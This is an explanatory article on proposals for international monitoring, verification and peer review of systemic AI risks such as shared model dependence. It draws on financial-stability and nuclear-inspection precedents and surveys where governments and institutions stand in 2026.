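# International monitoring and peer review of systemic risks from AI

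## What an international monitor of AI risk would do

An international monitor of AI risk would regularly gather and check information, on behalf of many governments, about weaknesses that would let an AI failure spread across companies, sectors and borders. Most proposals copy older arrangements: nuclear inspection, the World Health Organization's tracking of disease outbreaks, the committees that watch for banking crises, and the panel that summarizes climate science for governments. As of December 2026, no single body does the whole job for AI, though several do parts of it.

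A hypothetical case illustrates the monitor's job. Forty hospitals and a dozen banks across six countries have bought software from several vendors. The hospitals use it to rank incoming patients by urgency, and the banks use it to screen payments for fraud. Every vendor built its product on the same AI model, and the company that runs the model ships a faulty update. The hospitals go back to sorting patients by hand, with staff who have not done it for a year. The banks hold the payments they cannot screen, so some employers miss payroll, including some in countries where no bank uses the model.

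The faulty update is the *shock*, the event that sets off the damage. The shared dependence on one model is a *systemic vulnerability*, a lasting weakness that lets a shock spread. It existed for months before the update and will remain after the repair. *Systemic risk* is the risk that a failure spreads through connected firms, sectors or countries and disrupts the whole system.

Suppose any given AI model fails on one day in a hundred. If ten hospitals use ten unrelated models, the chance that all ten models fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰. If the hospitals share one model, the chance that they all lose it on the same day is 1 in 100. Each hospital has one bad day in a hundred in both cases. The hospitals may therefore not notice the shared risk, and an inspector who visits them one at a time will find no difference. Only someone who can look at all ten contracts together can tell whether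 the hospitals share a model.

A milder case than the hypothetical one occurred on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone in the United States and more than 2,800 in India. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, also listed Google's Gemini as affected. It reported that Claude slowed badly at 15:23 local time and was fixed at 18:16, while ChatGPT began having problems at 16:43 and recovered fully at 18:55. For about an hour and a half, a customer who kept one of the two as a backup for the other had trouble with both. The providers identified no common cause, and *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* (CircleID) left open whether the overlap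 was a coincidence or a sign of a dependency the companies unknowingly share. Finding out would require the fault records of all the companies, which no global body has a right to see.

Central bankers separate shocks from vulnerabilities because vulnerabilities are easier to monitor. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes shocks as inherently difficult to predict and focuses mostly on vulnerabilities, which staff can track as they build up or recede. Similarly, nobody could have known in August that Claude would slow down on the afternoon of 3 September, but somebody could count every quarter how many hospitals depend on it. A regularly measured quantity like this is called an *indicator*.

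### Two legal definitions of systemic risk

European law has two definitions of systemic risk, and they classify the hospital case differently. The older one comes from finance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the financial crisis, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy and the internal market. Any type of intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree", so a small clearing house can count as well as a giant bank.

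In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

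Now suppose that the model under the hospitals' software is a cheap one, two years old. It is no longer among the most advanced, so its failure falls outside the Act's definition however many hospitals go down with it. If the model is a new and powerful one the answer is less obvious, and it turns on the word "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, work through three readings:

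- The whole category of risk must be peculiar to the most advanced models. Hardly anything would pass, since older models also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- The *level* of risk must be markedly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest.
- The risk must come from some capability that the most advanced models have, whether or not lesser models have it too. Almost anything would pass, including plain text generation.

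Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open but conclude that the second reading best fits the Act and the Commission's guidelines. On that reading, an outage at a leading model is probably not a systemic risk under the Act, however great the danger to the hospitals, because servers that run old models also fail. The code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance supports the same reading. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other kinds of risk, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that these will get much attention in practice.

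Whether or not the narrow definition suits the Act, a monitor could not use it. A monitor's whole purpose is to find dependence that has built up unnoticed, and old, cheap, widely embedded models are a likely place for it. There is a decent case for the definition in the Act, since lawmakers wanted to place heavy duties on a few companies, and a bright line spares small firms and saves scarce enforcement staff. Hacker and colleagues accept this, but object that the Act builds the choice of whom to regulate into the meaning of the risk. The odd result, they argue, is that a model can lose its systemic status when a better one comes out, even though just as many people depend on it as before.

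The financial definition also has to be broadened somewhat. It covers the financial system, which has fairly clear boundaries, whereas the AI failure in the example starts in software and ends up disrupting emergency wards and leaving wages unpaid. Hacker and colleagues add that AI systems are more opaque than financial markets and more prone to feedback loops. The practice of examining the connections between components before the components themselves still applies to AI.

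### Four ways of finding out

A monitor can learn about such weaknesses in several ways. People often call all of them "monitoring", but they differ in who is examined, who examines, and what counts as passing.

In *reporting*, a company or a government describes itself. The standard is a *reporting framework*, a fixed set of questions to answer at set times or after an incident. The company behind the hospitals' model might state each year how many health-care products run on it, and after the faulty update it would file an *incident report* saying what went wrong and who was harmed. Nobody has checked the answers at this stage, so a report's quality depends on the knowledge and candour of whoever filled it in.

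*Verification* means checking a reported claim against evidence that the reporter does not control. If the company has reported that a backup system can take over within ten minutes, a verifier would ask to watch the switch happen, or would compare the claim with the hospitals' own logs. The verifier judges only whether the claim is true, so a company that truthfully reported having no backup would pass.

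*Peer review* puts a government under examination, and officials from other governments do the examining. They compare its laws and its oversight with a standard that the governments have agreed on. In the example they would ask whether the health ministry can compel a software vendor to name the model inside its product, and whether the ministry has ever done so. They would not test the model. (Scientists use the same phrase for the checking of one another's papers. That is a different activity, and "scientific review" is a better name for it here.)

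In a *scientific assessment*, experts examine the published research and set out what it shows, how certain it is and where specialists disagree. They judge the quality of the evidence, not individual companies or governments. They would ask, for example, whether models from rival companies, trained on similar data, tend to make the same mistakes. If they do, hospitals that spread their contracts over several suppliers gain less protection than they think.

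None of these can replace another. A country with excellent laws may do well in a peer review while its companies file false reports, and accurate reports are of little use if no one knows which of the reported facts are signs of danger. They also place very different demands on participants. Experts can write an assessment from published papers without anyone's permission, but a verifier needs access to a company's systems, which companies and their home governments guard closely.

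### The techno-prudential proposal

The idea of combining these activities comes from bank supervision. *Macroprudential* supervisors check whether banks are sound as a group, whereas ordinary supervisors check each bank by itself. The results can differ. In a downturn, it is prudent for one bank to sell its risky assets, but if every bank sells on the same day, prices collapse and all of them are worse off. Macroprudential supervisors therefore look for whatever the banks have in common. The tasks that the European Union gave its Systemic Risk Board form a cycle: collect and analyse information, identify and rank systemic risks, issue warnings, recommend remedies, and check whether anyone acted on them. At world level, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions (FSB 2024). It scans for vulnerabilities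 using a shared vocabulary, which it adopted so that members could agree on what they were looking at (FSB 2021). According to the FSB's *Vulnerabilities Assessment* page, the committee in charge passes its findings to whichever forum can act on them, and it runs exercises with the International Monetary Fund on unlikely but more disruptive scenarios.

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, August 2023) proposed the same approach for AI. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist and the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman then led the AI company Inflection. They called the approach "technoprudentialism", which means identifying and reducing risks to global stability without blocking innovation, much as financial institutions try to prevent crises without stopping growth. They asked for at least three regimes. In the first, a scientific body like the climate panel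 would establish facts and advise governments. In the second, the United States and China would work to slow the spread of dangerous systems, with a third party policing the limits and checks on chips and data centres borrowed from arms control. The third, a *Geotechnology Stability Board* modelled on the FSB, would pool expertise, pre-empt or respond to AI crises and deal directly with the largest technology companies.

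Bremmer and Suleyman want this board to have a power that goes far beyond anything the FSB, on which it is based, can do to a bank. If someone uploads an extremely dangerous model to the internet, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so, which they accept means some online censorship. The FSB only coordinates, and leaves action to national authorities. Bremmer and Suleyman also want AI governance to be watertight everywhere, because "a single breakout algorithm could cause untold damage", but they concede that the political will for any of this is lacking.

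Stopping the spread of a dangerous model may well require every country to take part, but monitoring vulnerabilities does not. A count of the hospitals that share a model is useful even if three governments refuse to supply their figures. The FSB half of the proposal's analogy is therefore the more practical one, but it has a weakness. Bank supervisors can work from balance sheets, which are all in units of money, and nothing like that exists for AI. The FSB itself cited limited data on the use of AI as an obstacle to monitoring it in finance, where data are better than in most sectors.

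The idea reached the United Nations within months. The Secretary-General had formed an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and Bremmer became one of its two rapporteurs. The body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), called for a global capacity to monitor, report and respond to systemic vulnerabilities, and suggested a "techno-prudential model" patterned on macroprudential supervision. The passage is four paragraphs long and gives little detail on design. A table of functions and timelines in the report puts monitoring and verification more than 36 months away, which means after December 2026, counting from publication.

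Nine months later, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI was more cautious in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It wrote that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It instead recommended lighter measures, including a scientific panel, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, and a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could voluntarily tell one another about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. According to the OECD, the recommendations helped inspire the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted the same month. The General Assembly set up the scientific panel in 2025.

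The members did not rule out an agency, and wrote that governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It could set safety standards, monitor AI systems that threaten peace or human rights, receive and investigate incident reports, verify that states keep their obligations, and coordinate emergency responses. The members drew lessons from older bodies, pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the FSB for the monitoring of severe risks, but warned against copying any of them whole. The IAEA, for instance, inspects a well-defined set of materials, and weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide. Inspectors of AI would have neither advantage.

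They also named possible thresholds for moving to a stronger body:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
- signs of "superintelligence" in AI systems.

All three thresholds concern AI that escapes control or accountability. The hospitals and banks in the example could fail together while running on a fully obedient and traceable model, and this would meet none of the thresholds, even though the same report elsewhere mentions a possible need to monitor "severe and systemic risks". The members also warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. They meant scientific assessment and policy dialogue to fill this gap. Those can alert governments to a danger that researchers have already studied, but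 they are poorly suited to finding out which hospitals run on which model, because that information is in private contracts and somebody has to ask for it.

### What exists in December 2026

Some of this work has begun in finance. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) covers how member authorities track the use of AI and includes a case study on dependence on a few suppliers. No other sector has a global counterpart. The four activities have developed very unevenly, and peer review is the least developed. Its closest equivalent is a UNESCO method that helps governments assess their own readiness for AI.

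| Activity | Does it exist for AI? | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | In part | Companies answer a voluntary OECD questionnaire; in the EU, providers of models with systemic risk in the Act's sense must report serious incidents |
| Verification | Not at world level | National AI institutes and private evaluators test some models |
| Peer review of governments | No | Nobody; UNESCO's method supports self-assessment |
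| Scientific assessment | Yes | The UN scientific panel; the expert group behind the International AI Safety Report |
| Watching for systemic vulnerabilities | In finance only | The FSB and its member authorities |

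## Choosing the body, its mandate and its members

Before monitoring can begin, governments have to create a monitor or give the job to an existing body. Either way, they must settle its legal form, members, staff, budget, powers and scope. Most of these choices involve trade-offs among credibility (whether governments and companies believe the monitor's findings), speed and access to evidence.

### Six design choices

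A treaty legally binds governments and usually outlasts the politicians who signed it, which makes it more credible, but it is slow. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges most countries to let the agency check all their nuclear material, followed only in 1968. Informal agreements can be much quicker. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, set up the FSB in April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, mostly by enlarging a forum that finance officials already ran.

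Companies cannot join a treaty, but they can sign an informal text. In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They were vaguer about sharing warnings, agreeing to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A signatory that does nothing faces no penalty, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta, the Chinese developers and the US government did not sign.

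Whether to admit every state depends on what the body is meant to monitor. The supply of advanced AI is concentrated in two countries. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A group of ten governments that included both could therefore cover nearly all the leading developers, and it would reach agreement faster than a group of 193. If those two countries stayed out, the other 191 would learn little about the strongest models. But countries everywhere use AI. Their governments know which of their services depend on which supplier, and they have little reason to share this with a group that excludes them. The IAEA has a workable compromise. Almost any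 state can join, while the 35-seat board reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and fills the rest by regional election.

Officials have a great advantage over independent experts as members because they can act on what they learn. A bank supervisor who hears that banks everywhere depend on one supplier can press her own banks about it. But officials also tend to go easy on one another, since each expects to be examined in turn. Outside experts have less reason to be polite, and the public is more likely to believe them, but companies will show an academic far less than they will show a regulator who is bound by secrecy law. Choosing experts doesn't keep politics out either. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly voted on the members of the UN's scientific panel, because it objected to a Russian on the list (Associated Press, *UN approves science panel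 on AI impact*). At the IAEA, professional inspectors gather the evidence, and governments on the board decide what to do about it. That arrangement would suit AI too, provided the staff can publish their findings before governments edit them.

An international monitor can lose much of its budget if a large funder withdraws. The World Health Organization cut its budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth after the United States, its largest funder, announced that it would leave. Fixed dues from every member are predictable unless a large member falls behind. Voluntary contributions arrive faster, but donors choose the projects. A levy on AI companies has some appeal because they create much of the risk, but the law would have to set the amount so that the monitor doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies it watches. The FSB avoids most of these problems because the Bank for International Settlements,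 which central banks own, houses it and pays most of its costs, but no comparable institution exists for AI.

Governments rarely allow an international body to demand documents from a company. Usually, the body asks a government, which uses national law to compel the company. This fails if the government has no such power. A health ministry, for example, cannot report which model a product uses if it cannot make the vendor disclose it. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to frontier models, and Tanner and colleagues note that it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Voluntary requests are quicker to agree on than legal duties, and companies with little to hide may answer them well, but others may not. Even a legal right does not guarantee access. In 1993 the IAEA invoked its right to a special inspection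 in North Korea, and the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That refusal still alerted other governments, which a company's failure to answer a voluntary questionnaire would not do.

Military AI is the easiest of the six to decide, though excluding it may cause the most difficulty. No major power will open its weapons programmes to foreign officials, so a monitor that insisted on covering them would probably never start. Yet the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Armed forces and hospitals buy models from some of the same companies. In a crisis, those companies might serve the armed forces first, leaving hospitals without the spare capacity they were counting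 on. A civilian monitor could assess part of this risk by asking each provider how much capacity it has promised to priority customers, without asking who they are.

### Four possible hosts

Four kinds of body come up most often as a host or a model. The table describes how these bodies work now; a version for AI could differ.

| | Treaty agency (the IAEA) | Informal network of authorities (the FSB) | Existing organisation (the OECD) | Network of national AI institutes |
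|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty | Agreement without legal force | Treaty; its AI principles are not binding | Informal, launched in 2024 |
| Members | Nearly all states | 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the US and China | 38 mostly rich countries, including the US but not China | A small group of governments; China was not a founder |
| Who does the work | Inspectors, under a board of governments | Central bankers, regulators and finance officials | Permanent staff and committees of officials | Government scientists |
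| Who pays | Mainly members' dues | Mainly the Bank for International Settlements | Members' dues and voluntary grants | Each institute's own government |
| Access to information | Legal right, within agreed limits | Whatever members can collect at home | Voluntary answers from companies | Mostly voluntary agreements with companies |
| Military use | Checks that civilian material stays out of weapons | Outside its remit | Outside its remit | Tests for misuse, such as help with weapons; does not inspect armies |

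A treaty agency has the best claim to credibility and, in the long run, to access. It would also take the longest to build, and two thirds of the Senate would have to approve before an American president could bring the United States into it.

One advantage of the FSB model is that the United States and China both belong. Its members also have legal power over the firms they discuss, so the network itself needs none. The model would be hard to copy for AI, because nearly every country has a central bank but few have an authority with comparable powers over AI. The hospital contracts in the example might fall to a health ministry, a data protection office or nobody.

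The OECD could start soonest because it has staff and already runs the voluntary questionnaire for AI companies that came out of the G7's Hiroshima process. However, political backing for that work seems weak. The questionnaire was updated in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts the following month.

The institutes have the best technical access to models, but their tests do not show how widely a model is used, for example in hospitals. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, several of which let it test models before release. The signatories of the Paris Declaration want the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to help make test results comparable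 across countries.

The most likely arrangement, at least for some years, is a division of labour in which the OECD collects reports, the institutes test models, and a network of authorities looks for shared weaknesses. At a Brookings dialogue in July 2026, one speaker described the UN's role as "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions instead of building new ones. This would be cheap and fairly quick. The danger is that some tasks, such as counting the hospitals at risk, will go undone because each body assumes another is doing them.

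### Two proposals for a new agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that builds on national law. Companies would have to notify their own government before any very large training run, and the agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. Countries would have an incentive to take part because, under a companion "Secure Chips Agreement", a country whose regime the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced AI chips. Like the IAEA, the agency would have a mandate to spread the benefits of the technology as well as police it.

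Belfield imagines this agency growing gradually out of the network of institutes, which would begin with joint evaluations. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would start to monitor compliance before trying out audits and inspections of data centres. He expects this to take years or decades.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different incentive in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organisation would certify jurisdictions whose oversight of AI meets an international standard, leaving national regulators to oversee individual companies. Participating states would ban imports of any goods whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to sell chips to that jurisdiction. One model is civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well governments oversee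 their airlines, and other governments can restrict airlines from countries that fall short.

In both plans the agency mainly examines governments, so it resembles peer review more than the nuclear label suggests. It also doesn't need access to the inner workings of every model. The plans differ in who could start them. Belfield's depends on the countries that control the supply of advanced chips, above all the United States. The trade ban needs large markets, so the EU and a few partners could in principle begin without the United States. The ban would be hard to enforce, though, because customs officers cannot tell from inspecting a circuit board whether its designer used an uncertified model to lay it out.

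Belfield counted on mandatory reporting in the United States, under a 2023 executive order, for the lowest layer of his structure. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation. The EU does have binding rules for the largest models, but the United States, which has most of the computing power, currently has no comprehensive federal regime for an agency to certify.

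Unlike the monitor described so far, both plans are aimed chiefly at dangerous models and at countries that fail to control them, so neither would reveal the hospitals' shared model. Certification could help if the standard required governments to be able to say which AI suppliers their hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, though many would fail at first.

### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

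The IAEA comparison has attracted so much criticism that it now has a literature of its own. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She lists the common objections:

- Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy.
- AI is digital and hard to detect.
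- Private companies and other non-state actors do much of the research.
- People disagree about how large the risks are.
- AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

Belfield answers the second objection by pointing out that training a frontier model takes large, expensive and visible data centres full of chips that very few companies can make. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, but between one and three for many steps in the AI supply chain. On this measure, AI is easier to control than nuclear technology. He acknowledges that this assumes progress will continue to come from ever larger amounts of computing. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites made giant data centres unnecessary, his proposals would be "much less motivating". His answer also covers only training. Anyone who has a trained model's file can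 copy it, which is impossible with uranium.

Hatz defends the analogy on other grounds, arguing that it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows what is likely to fail, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble uranium very closely. This seems right, but it is a defence of studying the IAEA, and someone who accepts it could still think that an IAEA for AI is a bad plan.

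The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for Belfield's proposal. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control fissile raw materials and hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals cannot be expected to find such a proposal fair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable shared understanding about AI.

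This creates a dilemma for any scheme that uses chips as the reward. The agency gets its power from being able to withhold them, but withholding them makes it look like the Baruch Plan to a government that already faces American export controls. A body that only counts dependencies and issues warnings has nothing to withhold, so it avoids this problem but has less influence over governments that would rather not take part.

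### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Associated Press. She said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

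The objection about authority is weak against this panel, which summarises evidence and cannot order anyone to do anything. It is much stronger against a monitor with the power to demand information. Many of the companies with secrets worth stealing are American, and the United States would supply much of the evidence, which officials from rival states might read. Anyone who wants the United States to join has to address this, perhaps by letting national authorities hold the raw data and send the monitor only totals.

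The American position did not soften during the year. In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). At the same meeting, the heads of two American companies asked for more than their government would accept. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common international standards and fast incident reporting, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted systems for verification (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

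The US administration is less isolated than Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. In June, thirty-four countries joined the United States in a statement that favours growth over restriction, although Tanner and colleagues report that many members of the American-led supply-chain group behind it wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Russia also told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The administration also cooperates with other countries when the subject is narrow enough. The NYU centre mentions a limited deal with China on AI incidents, which may matter more for a systemic monitor than most of the year's speeches.

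By contrast, China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The Chinese state agency's account of the agreement mentions no inspections or reporting duties. Participants in the Brookings dialogue noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described the organisation as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. That may change, since the organisation is new. China also says it wants the UN at the centre, and The Irish Times, in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), described it as not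 opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. Nobody has yet tested how much access to its own companies China would grant.

Many developing countries want the technology as well as a say in the rules. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. At a summit in Barbados in November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A monitor that only asks these governments for data will get few answers. The IAEA faced the same problem and has always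 helped its members with nuclear medicine and power as well as inspecting them.

Another group of governments wants a stronger body and is not waiting for the two largest powers. In September leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It proposes that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The signatories include Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Kazakhstan also signed, and it belongs to both China's new organisation and the American supply-chain group, which suggests that smaller countries, at least, do not see these groups as mutually exclusive.

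In Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue it. The Global Dialogue, where all 193 UN members could discuss such a framework, is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

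## Deciding which vulnerabilities to watch and how to measure them

Nobody can measure "too much dependence on AI" as such. A monitor has to turn the worry into a particular vulnerability, the route by which a shock would spread, an indicator, a source of data, and a level of the indicator that prompts a closer look. For the hospitals that use AI to rank patients, the result might be:

- Vulnerability: most emergency departments in a region rely on the same model.
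- Route: the model fails, every department slows down at once, and ambulances have nowhere quicker to go.
- Indicator: the largest share of the region's emergency patients whose ranking depends on any one model.
- Data source: the hospitals' contracts, plus a statement from each vendor naming the model inside its product.
- Level: 15%, if the region can cope with losing the software for 20% of its patients.

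The choice of indicator depends on how the vulnerability would lead to harm. If staff could sort patients by hand as quickly as the software does, even a share of 80% would do little harm, and the monitor would do better to measure how often staff practise. The threshold depends on how much disruption the region can absorb, with a margin for error. Using a past average instead would require no knowledge of ambulances, but the average rises along with the dependence, so a slow build-up might never trigger a closer look.

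### Indicators for finance

The most developed attempt at this for AI is the FSB's October 2025 report, which South Africa's G20 presidency requested. It takes its four main vulnerabilities from the FSB's report of a year earlier (FSB, 2024).

| Vulnerability | How a shock could spread | One proposed indicator | What authorities collected in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on few suppliers | A supplier fails and many firms lose a critical service together | Number of critical AI services that rest on one supplier or closely connected ones | Many asked about outside suppliers; few asked how critical the services were |
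| Correlated market behaviour | Firms with similar models or data sell at the same moment | Number of firms using each popular pre-trained model | Very little |
| Cyber risk | Attackers use AI, or break into an AI supplier that many firms share | Number of AI-related attacks on the sector | Many counted cyber incidents in general |
| Weak model governance | Firms act on wrong outputs that nobody has checked | Extent of automated decisions without a human involved | Many asked firms how they manage their models |

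The last column summarises the FSB's survey of its members, which drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected some data on the use of AI, most often through questionnaires to financial firms, many of them voluntary. Fewer than half collected data annually, and none more often, so a bank could move its customer service to a new model and back between two surveys without its supervisor noticing.

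The answers are also hard to compare. Some authorities define AI as the OECD or the EU's AI Act does, others have their own definition, and a few have none. Firms disagree about what counts as a third-party model. A bank that buys a model and adapts it may report it as "third-party" or as "internally developed", so two banks with the same dependence on suppliers can give opposite answers. Financial regulators have no authority over most of these suppliers, so they learn about them from the banks.

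Correlated behaviour is especially hard to measure. Direct indicators, such as the results of stress tests on interacting AI models, do not exist yet, and the FSB has found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets. Outages offer one way to look for such effects, because they take a tool away from all its users at once. The FSB cites a working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. A health monitor could likewise check whether emergency waiting times changed on 3 September 2026. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) proposes a more direct measure for AI investment advisers, an index of how fragile a market becomes when they all sell together, and a way to calculate it that protects privacy.

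The FSB suggests using proxies where direct figures are missing, but these can mislead. AI patents grew as a share of the largest US banks' patent applications for most of a decade, then levelled off for about three years. Yet a fortnightly Census Bureau survey showed US lenders' use of AI rising sharply in 2025. Both measures may be accurate, since a bank that rents a model has nothing to patent. Someone who watched only patents would have concluded that banks were losing interest in AI, when many may have been becoming more dependent on outside suppliers.

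### Following a dependence down the supply chain

The FSB's case study examines how financial firms depend on suppliers of generative AI. It divides the supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer. Two banks that buy different applications may still depend on the same model, as the hospitals did, or on different models in the same cloud.

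For each service, the FSB wants authorities to ask whether its failure would stop a critical operation, how many firms use the same supplier, how easily they could switch, and whether those firms matter to the whole financial system. Authorities have to combine the answers, because heavy reliance on one supplier isn't always dangerous. If every bank in a country used the same chatbot to draft emails, for example, an outage would only be a nuisance.

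Britain has some of the best public data. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, third parties had implemented 33% of financial firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named model suppliers made up 44% of those firms named, up from 18%. Firms rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly material. On these figures, concentration was rising quickly, but mostly in uses where a failure would do limited damage. However, the figures are two years old, and the firms judged materiality for themselves. Counting how often firms name a supplier also gives a small experiment the same weight as a system that screens every payment.

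The FSB found that few authorities assess how critical AI services are, and it found little evidence that any of them study in depth how easily firms could replace those services. It lists dozens of indicators but sets no threshold for any of them, which is understandable because nobody has enough past data to know what is normal. A monitor could still start with a rule about change, such as looking more closely whenever the top three suppliers' share rises by ten points in two years (in Britain it rose by 26).

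In 2026, the FSB has focused more on conduct than on measurement. It warned G20 finance ministers about frontier AI and cyber risk (FSB, 2026). It has also issued 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026).

### Concentration by country

Competition authorities already have an indicator of concentration with a threshold, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

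The same sum works for countries. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the United States' share of AI supercomputing power at 75% and China's at 15%, which together contribute 75² + 15² = 5,850. The other 10% adds at most 10² = 100, if one country has all of it, and only 20 if five countries have 2% each. The index therefore lies between 5,850 and 5,950. Because small shares add so little once squared, a monitor can estimate the index closely even if most of the smaller countries refuse to supply figures.

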